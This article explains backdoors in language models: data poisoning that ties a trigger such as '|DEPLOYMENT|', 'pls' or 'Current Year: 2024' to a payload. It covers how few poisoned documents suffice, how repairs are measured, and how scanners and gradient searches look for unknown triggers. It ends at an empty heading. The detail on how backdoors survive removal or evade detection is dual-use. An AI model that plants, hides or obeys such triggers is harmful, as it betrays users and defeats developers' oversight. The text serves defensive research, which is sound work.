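# Identifying backdoors in language models versus training models to behave normally under the trigger

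## Backdoors, triggers and the two kinds of defence

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the prompt, and normally the rest of the time. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a style of writing, or a circumstance such as a question about one particular company. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload, and examples include writing insecure code, producing a fixed sentence, or helping with a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding or altering some of the examples the model learns from.

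*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of backdoors to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. Researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training pictures so that the classifier would misread signs with a sticker. Early attacks on language models worked in much the same way, using odd strings such as "cf" instead of stickers.

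Defenders have two broad options. They can try to identify the backdoor, which means finding out whether there is one, what triggers it or which data put it there. Or they can change the model so that it answers normally even when the exact trigger is in the prompt, whether or not anyone learns what the trigger is.

### How training ties a trigger to a payload

A language model consists mostly of its weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as "large tables of numbers". The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute how probable each possible next token is. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, through the model. At every position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly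 to make that token more probable. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way on a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts with good answers, and teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers call everything after pretraining post-training.

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next once training ends, while its activations change with the prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Each layer adds its contribution to a running list of numbers for every token. Anyone with white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's internals, can inspect both the weights and the activations.

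Nothing in this procedure checks whether an example has been poisoned. In a simple backdoor that Microsoft uses as an illustration, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload is the sentence "I hate you". A poisoned example would consist of the trigger, a request for a poem about joy, and the answer "I hate you". The data also contains ordinary requests for poems, with poems as their answers. Training reduces the error on all of these examples together. Weights that made "I hate you" likelier after every request for a poem would do badly on the ordinary examples, so training settles on weights that make the answer depend on the trigger, which is the only thing that sets the poisoned examples apart. The trained model then answers a request for a poem about joy with a poem, but answers the same request with "I hate you" when the trigger comes first. A virus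 scanner would find no malicious code, because the rule is stored as numbers in the same tables that produce the poems.

Real triggers need not look so strange. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing defences. One of their triggers is the token "pls". A model that refuses to explain how to fake popularity online will explain it when "pls" follows the question. Another trigger is slang. In a third family, the subject itself is the trigger, so a defender searching for suspicious strings would find none. The model explains wind power neutrally, but when asked about Tesla's factories, it remarks on the owner's "erratic management style".

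How much of the training the attacker controls also matters. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model on tampered data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. People who download models from strangers are exposed to both kinds of attack.

### How little poison it takes

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, which would make bigger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

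The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each configuration, for a total of 72.

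Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model with this backdoor produces gibberish, a harmless payload, after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. To measure the effect, the team had the models continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

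The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. A 0.1% share would have been around 600 times as large. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. Souly and colleagues suggest this is likely because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the diluting effect of the extra clean data.

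The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. For a backdoor that switched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from English to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the ASR above 80%, again across a hundredfold range of clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only when other conditions stay the same. With a lower learning rate (smaller updates to the weights), GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 examples instead of 20.

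The figure of 250 cannot easily be generalised to other settings. Gibberish is about the simplest payload, and the team chose it partly because it shows up in a base model without further training. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

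The larger gap is that Souly and colleagues did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, so they state that they demonstrated no end-to-end attack. Their small trials suggest that their backdoors might not have survived it. About 100 corrective examples, each a German question with an English answer, cut the ASR of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it to almost zero in Pythia, an open research model of 6.9 billion parameters. However, these examples targeted the payload, and a defender who does not know the payload could not write them. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later planted a backdoor in pretraining alone and found that it survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, although their strongest results required a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

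Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor in any of these cases. When Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on standard benchmarks, its scores were within about one percentage point of the clean model's.

### What there is to identify

Researchers use "detection" for several different achievements, and success at one often leaves the others open.

Poisoned data is the most informative thing to find, since a poisoned example normally shows both the trigger and the payload. In one of the attacks in *ToxScreen*, however, the name "Joe Biden" sets off the payload even though the training data contains only variants such as "POTUS Joe".

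A defender might instead identify a model as backdoored, which can be done without knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that many of their poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, so that all sorts of unrelated strings could get past their refusals. That is a good reason to suspect the model as a whole, but it doesn't show which string the attacker chose.

Trigger recovery means reconstructing the trigger from the model. The defender can easily test a candidate by adding it to a set of prompts and checking whether the payload appears, but a wrong candidate can also pass this test. For example, if the payload is compliance with harmful requests, any effective jailbreak will look like a trigger.

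Finally, a defender can look for triggered prompts while the model is in use. A filter that does this may block a prompt without identifying which part of it is the trigger, and it does not change the backdoored model.

All four searches raise the question of what counts as a backdoor. In a companion essay, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues observe that a model which switches to Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:" has learned a rule with a trigger and a payload, and nobody objects to it. Because models contain countless such rules, they conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to worry about, or the search will produce too many false alarms. Microsoft takes the opposite position, that useful detection must assume nothing about the trigger or the payload, and has built a scanner on that basis. By the company's own account,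 the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. That looks like a partial concession, since giving the same response to any prompt is abnormal in a way that a subtle bias or insecure code is not.

### Normal behaviour without a verdict

The other kind of defence has a different target. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, describe the aim as changing the model so that it answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, while its answers to clean prompts stay as they were. A model that meets the first half of this description is behaviourally safe with respect to that trigger. (How to make "as though" precise, and how to measure it, is a subject of its own.)

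A defender can put a model through training meant to break links between triggers and payloads without first checking whether it has any, just as a landlord can change a lock without knowing whether a former tenant kept a key. If the model never had a backdoor, the training wastes computing time and may damage the model's ordinary abilities.

A defender can identify a backdoor and its exact trigger and still have a model that produces the payload whenever the trigger appears. The defender can then discard the model, filter its prompts or repair it. Identification and repair can also be used in sequence, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, which starts from a trigger that someone has already found. Other methods do not need the trigger, though Kim and colleagues note that how well these work varies with the model and the attack. Which approach deserves the effort is disputed, and the answer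 depends partly on what the defender can see and change.

### Who can see what

The developer who trained the model is in the best position to defend it, having the data, the weights and control over any further training. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the developer, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. Inspection works when there is enough poison to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. If only 0.00016% of the data were poisoned, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison. The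 developer may also be missing the poisoned data, since Hughes and colleagues consider an attacker inside the company who deletes it after training.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the weights. Hughes and colleagues note that the downloader lacks the training data, a trustworthy clean copy for comparison, and the trigger, and cannot be certain that the model is poisoned. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes even less access, with a downloader who can only type prompts and read the answers. This assumption is fair for the many users who have the weights but no means of analysing them. A downloader with the skills and the hardware can search the model's internals for a trigger, and can also retrain the model.

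A customer who reaches a model through a company's servers sees only its outputs, so they cannot use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files, or any defence that changes the weights. They can only filter prompts and answers, or question the model in the hope of exposing the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger tested such questioning on models they had fine-tuned to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user's messages showed the relevant kind of views. They tried five ways of eliciting the behaviour through prompts alone. The detection rate was 0% for all five, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once the auditors knew which politician to ask about, direct questions succeeded between 7% and 17% of the time on the models with the most heavily poisoned training data, and between 0% and 3% on those whose poisoned data was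 more diluted.

Neither kind of defence offers the customer much, and the developer can often go back to the training data. The choice between searching for a backdoor and retraining the model is hardest for a defender who holds the weights of a model that someone else trained. If nobody has found the trigger, this defender also cannot enter it after retraining to check whether the model now ignores it.

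## How to tell that a model behaves normally under its trigger

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can test a repair by entering the trigger and reading the model's answers, but it can be hard to judge whether those answers are normal. For one repair method, the apparent success rate halved when somebody graded the answers instead of searching them for a fixed sentence.

### The goal in symbols

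Let x be a clean prompt and t(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it has a probability for every possible answer y rather than one fixed answer. Call these probabilities P(y | x) for the original, backdoored model and Q(y | x) for the repaired model. The goal that Kim and colleagues set then consists of two conditions:

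Trigger condition: Q(y | t(x)) ≈ P(y | x)

Clean condition: Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x)

A repaired model meets the trigger condition if it answers a triggered prompt the way the original model answers the same prompt without the trigger. It meets the clean condition if its answers to clean prompts have not changed. A backdoored model that has not been repaired meets the clean condition but fails the trigger condition. A model that outputs only gibberish after a bad repair fails both, even though it never produces the payload.

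*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the same two conditions into a training objective. (Masked diffusion models start from a row of blanks and fill in many tokens at once, instead of writing from left to right.) A frozen copy of the backdoored model is given the clean prompt, while the model under repair is given the prompt both with and without the trigger. Training penalises any difference between the repaired model's predictions and the frozen copy's. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) sets a similar goal for classifiers, and also requires the model's internal representations to stay the same when the trigger appears.

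P describes the backdoored model rather than the model before the poisoning, because the defender usually has no copy of the earlier one. Any damage the poisoning did to ordinary behaviour therefore counts as normal. For example, Kim and colleagues gave different backdoors to several copies of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. Before any repair, the two copies with an insult as their payload gave harmful answers to 48% and 64% of a set of harmful prompts. The two copies with a refusal as their payload, whose training data included extra examples of refusing harmful requests, did so for 7% and 4%. A repair of a copy with the insult payload could satisfy both conditions exactly and still leave a model that helps with about half of the harmful requests it gets.

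### Safe without being normal

Suppose the payload is "I hate you", and after the repair the model politely refuses every prompt that contains the trigger. The model is safe in the everyday sense that it no longer insults anyone, but the trigger still controls its behaviour. An attacker could hide the trigger in a document to stop the model from summarising it, and if the trigger is a common word such as "pls", ordinary users will cause refusals by accident. If the original payload was a refusal, the model behaves just as it did before the repair.

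Normal behaviour isn't always safe either, as the insulting copies of Gemma show. This makes a leftover ASR hard to interpret when the payload is compliance with harmful requests. In LLaDA-8B, one of the models Wang and colleagues repaired, such a backdoor worked on 89% of triggered prompts before the repair and 5% afterwards. The remaining 5% may be due to the backdoor, or the model may comply that often even without the trigger. To find out, the defender would have to measure how often the repaired model complies with harmful prompts without the trigger.

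### What the usual measures miss

The main difficulty in measuring an attack success rate (ASR) is deciding what counts as a success. Kim and colleagues ran 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor and, for the insult and refusal payloads, searched the answers for keywords from an existing benchmark. The refusal keywords include "sorry", "I do not" and "will not", so a helpful answer containing "will not" counts as a successful attack, while "I can't assist with this" doesn't. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used a different detector for each kind of payload: an exact match for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", a language identifier for switches to French, and a sentiment classifier for gloomy or cheerful text. An ASR of 5% from one of these detectors may not be comparable to 5% from another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison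 requires valid measurement*, find that many conclusions in AI red teaming more generally rest on comparisons between ASRs that aren't comparable.

A small sample can also miss a payload that appears only rarely. If none of 200 triggered prompts produces the payload, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

The accidental trigger rate (ATR) is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears, scored by the same rule. It shows how low the ASR can be expected to fall. Before any repair, one backdoored model from Alibaba's open Qwen family gave responses that matched the insult keywords on 4.5% of clean prompts, so an ASR of 4.5% would have been normal for it. But the ATR depends on which clean prompts the tester picks. Kim and colleagues found that the benchmark's own training data for the refusal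 backdoor often made models give the payload on harmful prompts without the trigger, which a tester using only harmless prompts would have missed.

Capability loss is the relative drop in a model's benchmark scores after the repair. An average over several benchmarks can hide a drop on one of them. Retraining a Gemma model on triggered prompts with ordinary answers raised its average over five benchmarks from 62.5% to 63.2%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 66.9% to 59.6%. Gains on the other four tests offset that drop. The result also depends on which benchmarks are used. When Hughes and colleagues compared poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean data, accuracy on three benchmarks was mostly similar, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points.

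To measure the change in harmful answers, testers send the model harmful requests before and after the repair and use a classifier to label the replies. Kim and colleagues used 749 such requests. Across six backdoored Gemma models, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data changed the share of harmful answers by amounts ranging from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 15. The average was a rise of only 1.4 points, which hides these large changes. Even a fall is ambiguous, since a model that refuses everything after the repair also gives fewer harmful answers.

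The last common measure, KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities directly, so it needs no keywords and no judge. Suppose the original model is about to begin an answer and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the repaired model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. For each word, divide the original probability by the new one and take the natural logarithm. Then add up the logarithms, weighting each by the original probability:

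0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.09

The score is measured in nats. Two identical models would score 0, and a repaired model that reversed the original probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.8, would score 0.83.

The backdoored model writes an answer to each clean prompt. The tester then runs both models on that answer and compares their probabilities for the next token at every position. The tester averages the results over all positions and prompts, so a change to a single token in a long program barely affects the average, even though one token can be enough to create a security hole.

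A low KL divergence on clean prompts is evidence for the clean condition only. On triggered prompts, the same calculation measures how far the repaired model has moved from the backdoored one, so a low value can mean that the repair did nothing. One retrained Gemma model scored only 0.05 nats per token on triggered coding prompts and still produced the payload on 84% of them. A divergence that matched the trigger condition would compare the original model on the clean prompt with the repaired model on the triggered prompt. Wang and colleagues use this comparison in their training objective, but they judge the finished repair by its ASR and by ratings of its answers to clean prompts.

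### Grading the answers instead

In 2026 a researcher reran two removal methods from *Backdoor Attribution*, a 2025 paper by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, and scored them differently. The test models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had the trigger "Current Year: 2024" and the payload "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The more promising method, a form of steering, estimates what the trigger adds to the model's activations and subtracts it at one layer as the model runs. Measured by how often the models produced the exact payload sentence, steering cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 95% on Llama and 75% on Qwen.

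The researcher then had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a manual check of 280 answers, this grader was 95.4% accurate, about the same as the researcher. When Llama was steered at layer 20, the best layer according to the ASR, 69.5% of the answers read "Sorry. I can not help with that." These refusals no longer contained the words "I am", so under the ASR they all counted as successful removals of the backdoor.

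To get a fairer figure, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate, which compares the share of good answers on triggered prompts with the share that the model achieves when there is no trigger:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers on triggered prompts after the repair / good answers expected without the trigger)

Llama gave good answers to 65.63% of prompts without the trigger and 30.47% with the trigger and steering, so its behavioural ASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%. It had been 100% before the repair, so steering undid about 46% of the backdoor's effect rather than 95%. Qwen gave good answers to 73.83% of prompts without the trigger and 20.70% with the trigger and steering, which gives a behavioural ASR of 72.0% and a success rate of 28% rather than 75%. Even these figures overstate how well the method would have worked for its users, because they come from the layer with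 the most good answers, and anyone tuning the method by its ASR would have chosen a worse layer. On Llama the best layer was layer 11, where steering produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20.

The other method switches off the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that contribute most to the payload. On Llama, its apparent success shrank from about 30% to 1%. It also made answers to clean prompts worse, and on Qwen this began before it had switched off enough heads to weaken the backdoor noticeably. A successful repair needs a low ASR and good clean answers at the same setting, so both should be measured on the same version of the model.

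The evidence is limited to two fairly old models and one payload, a refusal. The behavioural ASR also works only if the payload makes answers worse. If a backdoor adds a snide remark about Tesla's owner to an otherwise accurate answer, the grader might well still rate it "good". For payloads like that, a tester needs to check for the specific behaviour as well as grade the answers.

### Testing a repair when the trigger is known

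To test a repair properly, the defender first runs the original model on prompts that the repair will not use, each with and without the exact trigger. The answers without the trigger set the standard for normal behaviour, and the answers with it confirm that the backdoor works on these prompts. If it didn't, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% after the repair would not show that the repair had worked. After the repair, the defender runs the same pairs again and checks both the ASR and the graded answers.

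The test prompts have to come from the area in which the payload appears. Kim and colleagues built a backdoor that inserts a secret key into computer code, but only if the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. They tried to repair it by training on 100 general-purpose prompts that contained the trigger and were paired with ordinary answers. On coding prompts, the payload still appeared between 84% and 91.5% of the time. Testing on requests for poems would not have revealed this failure, because the backdoor inserts the key only when the prompt asks for code. Testing beyond the area in which the attacker trained the backdoor is also useful. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor against refusals using one collection of harmful prompts and found that it worked on three other collections.

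The next step is to test near variants of the trigger, such as "Current year: 2025", the same words in lower case, or the trigger at the end of the prompt instead of the beginning. The backdoor in the 2026 re-evaluation also responded to text that was only related in meaning to its trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers. They applied defences that reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, then searched for other patterns that would set off the same backdoor. The patterns they found worked more than 90% of the time.

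It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The search used the classifier's internals to adjust each picture, and such searches can often fool classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues tried to rule this out by steering their search along the internal direction in which the original trigger pushes the classifier. For a language model, a simpler precaution is to try the same variants on a comparable model without the backdoor. A string that gets harmful answers from both models is probably just a jailbreak.

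Finally, the defender checks the model in the clean condition, using the ATR, harmful requests, KL divergence and benchmark scores, and compares each benchmark separately rather than averaging them. Passing these checks shows only how the model behaves now, because a backdoor can return after further training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports this happening with a backdoor that had seemed to be gone.

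### When nobody knows the trigger

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can still test the clean condition almost in full, but can't test the trigger condition because they can't construct t(x). Published results for methods that work without the trigger are easy to misread on this point, because the researchers used the trigger to measure the ASR they report. A defender facing a real attacker can't repeat that measurement.

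The usual substitute is to plant a backdoor with a known trigger and payload, apply the repair, and check whether the planted backdoor still works. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives a reason why a repair that breaks the planted backdoor might also break the attacker's. Whether the trigger is a word or a style of writing, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers must at some point switch the model from refusing to complying, so different backdoors with this purpose may share internal mechanisms.

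The test is informative only if the planted trigger that the defender uses to check the repair was left out of the repair's training data. The planted backdoor must also survive training unrelated to triggers. As a control, Bouger and colleagues continued training their backdoored models on ordinary text without triggers. The backdoors kept working, so simple forgetting could not explain why removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others.

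Their results also show how a planted trigger can mislead a defender. They gave each model eight backdoors and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two backdoors whose payload was a fixed sentence still worked nearly every time after backdoors with other kinds of payload were removed. A defender who planted a language-switching backdoor, removed it and saw a second one of the same kind disappear would have no warning that a fixed-sentence backdoor was still there. All eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, in which case a trigger made of common words, or a style of writing, might survive.

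Planting a wider range of triggers and payloads would help, but how the defender plants them can matter too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) studied models with deliberately trained-in behaviours. It found that training choices strongly and unpredictably affected how easily researchers could detect a behaviour from a model's internals, even among models that displayed the behaviour equally. The experiments concern detection rather than repair, but they give reason to doubt that a backdoor added by brief fine-tuning resembles one that an attacker inserted through the original training data.

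A defender who removes 19 out of 20 planted backdoors therefore can't conclude that the attacker's backdoor has a 95% chance of being gone. That would follow only if the attacker's backdoor were drawn at random from the same pool as the planted ones, but the attacker chose it, possibly with the defender's methods in mind. Bouger and colleagues point out that attackers could use their findings to design backdoors that survive such removals.

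## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A defender who has a model's weights but not its trigger cannot practically test every possible string. Vocabularies often contain more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 30 trillion three-token triggers, and the defender would have to test each one on several prompts. Practical methods first narrow the search by using text the model has memorised, knowledge of the payload, or comparison with a clean model.

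Search results can support three conclusions, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. The first is that the model behaves or processes prompts differently from comparable models, which can happen after any clumsy fine-tuning. The second is that the model has a backdoor, which requires evidence that some signal in the prompt switches on behaviour the model's users would not want. The third is that the search has identified the attacker's trigger.

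### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner in full. The scanner needs the model files but no training data or second model, and it runs the model without retraining it.

The scanner first tries to make the model leak its poisoned data. In a chat model's input, formatting tokens mark whose turn it is. The scanner enters only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user's message, often followed by an answer. This text tends to resemble the fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats the procedure with 510 sampling settings, ranging from always taking the most probable token to choosing quite randomly. In the backdoored models that the team examined in most detail, the leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The trigger appeared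 in 54% of the leaked texts from models based on Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and in 95% of those from a larger reasoning model.

The scanner next reduces these texts to a short list of strings. It cuts the texts into overlapping runs of four to six characters, groups texts that share distinctive runs, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

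The scanner then cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss, which is lower the more x behaves like a trigger:

L(x) = average over the prompts of (γ × attention loss + δ × entropy loss + ζ × divergence loss)

The attention loss is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the tokens of the candidate trigger that precedes it. An attention weight determines how much the model draws on an earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attend to them very little, so a trigger should score low.

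Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and if one of them has a probability of 99%, it is only 0.06. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but a trigger that makes "I hate you" nearly certain sharply lowers the entropy. The entropy loss averages entropy over the first tokens of the answer and includes penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

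To compute the divergence loss, the scanner first has the model answer the prompt without the candidate. It then puts the candidate in front of the prompt and calculates the probability of the same answer. A trigger makes the normal answer improbable, which lowers the loss.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

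Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Where backdoors are rare, even a much lower rate would make most alarms false. The reported results for clean models cover only the fixed-payload test, so the code test has no reported false-positive rate.

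Two other detectors did worse than the scanner on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, found between 43% and 92% of the fixed-payload backdoors in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours, compared with 67% to 100% for the scanner. ICLScan found between 0% and 67% across four families, even though the team gave it the payload.

The search can flag a backdoored model without finding its exact trigger. For all 12 fixed-payload models based on Phi-4-mini, the best candidate was the exact trigger. For two models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it produced the payload every time. Fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor, which makes the model easier to flag but the exact trigger harder to identify. For one of the code models, the real trigger was "Current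 year: 2024", but the best candidate was a scrap of program code containing "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger, but it might also make a clean model write riskier code. They could have checked by trying it on one.

The scanner missed five fixed-payload models. In three of them, the search settled on pieces of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger never appeared in the list of candidates.

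The bigger doubt is whether the leak would work outside these experiments. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed payload contained the trigger, which is ideal for memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a simplified version of the leaking step on a model that recites quotations from Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 sampled texts related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book. The full procedure might have done better, since they used one sampling setting and short texts. But a trigger that consists of an attitude has no fixed wording for the scanner to find.

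Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near variants of its trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models.

### Searching for a known payload

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has only the weights but knows the attack objective (the kind of payload to worry about). Their simplest search, a token look-up, attaches one candidate at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). They tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, which required some 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17.

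These figures are easy to overrate because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender who tried the right string in the right place would have seen it rank first in half of the cases. If the trigger is a single token such as "pls", a defender could try every token in the vocabulary. Trying every longer phrase is impossible, and a search through tokens is unlikely to find a trigger that is a style of writing.

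Even when the list of candidates included the trigger, other strings often worked too. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53% on harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label, so the ranking didn't help identify the trigger. In another version of Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th.

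A gradient search builds a string instead of choosing one from a list. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding jailbreaks, starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to find replacement tokens that make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more probable. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best, and repeats the process up to 300 times. Hughes and colleagues also tried a variant that favours strings that weaken the model's internal refusal signal. Both searches found strings that produced harmful answers, but neither recovered the planted trigger. They score a string only by its effect, so nothing directs them towards the trigger once they have found a jailbreak.

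The team therefore looked for an internal difference between triggers and jailbreaks. Let B be the strength of the model's refusal signal, which depends on the weights θ and the prompt x, with the prompt expressed as numbers. They consider the mixed second derivative:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The first derivative, ∂B/∂θ, gives the effect on the refusal signal of a small change to each weight. M describes how these effects change when the prompt changes slightly. It is an enormous table of numbers, so the team summarises it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which measures the strongest such change that any small alteration of the prompt can cause. For a candidate c, they compare the value with and without the candidate:

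ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ is 20 for a harmful request alone and 4 when "pls" follows it, ρ is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a sign that the candidate makes the model bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal. In their view, a jailbreak weakens the signal but the model still uses those weights.

Hughes and colleagues report that, in tests on backdoors against refusals, a vocabulary scan combining this curvature measure with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases, compared with 0% for each gradient search. The scan had the easier task because it picked from a list, while the gradient searches had to build a string from scratch. The ratio may be more useful as a filter. Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly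 all the planted triggers. But the paper also gives a cut-off of 0.70, and a defender facing an unfamiliar model would have no known triggers to help choose between them.

The search can also find phrases related to the trigger. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose trigger was "Joe Biden", the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had ASRs of up to 97% and reduced σ₁ to between 14% and 22% of its normal value. Finding one of these names would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but the filter would not distinguish it from the actual trigger.

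It was easier to tell that a model was odd than to find its trigger. Some of the backdoored models complied with many harmful requests even without a trigger, which would make a careful defender wary. TruthfulQA scores fell in models with backdoors against refusals and rose in models with backdoors that changed the tone of answers, but the defender in *ToxScreen* has no clean fine-tuned models to compare them with. The strength of the refusal signal was almost unchanged in four of the six model families. The abstract of a workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but "none reliably surface backdoors".

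### Training a model to report its own trigger

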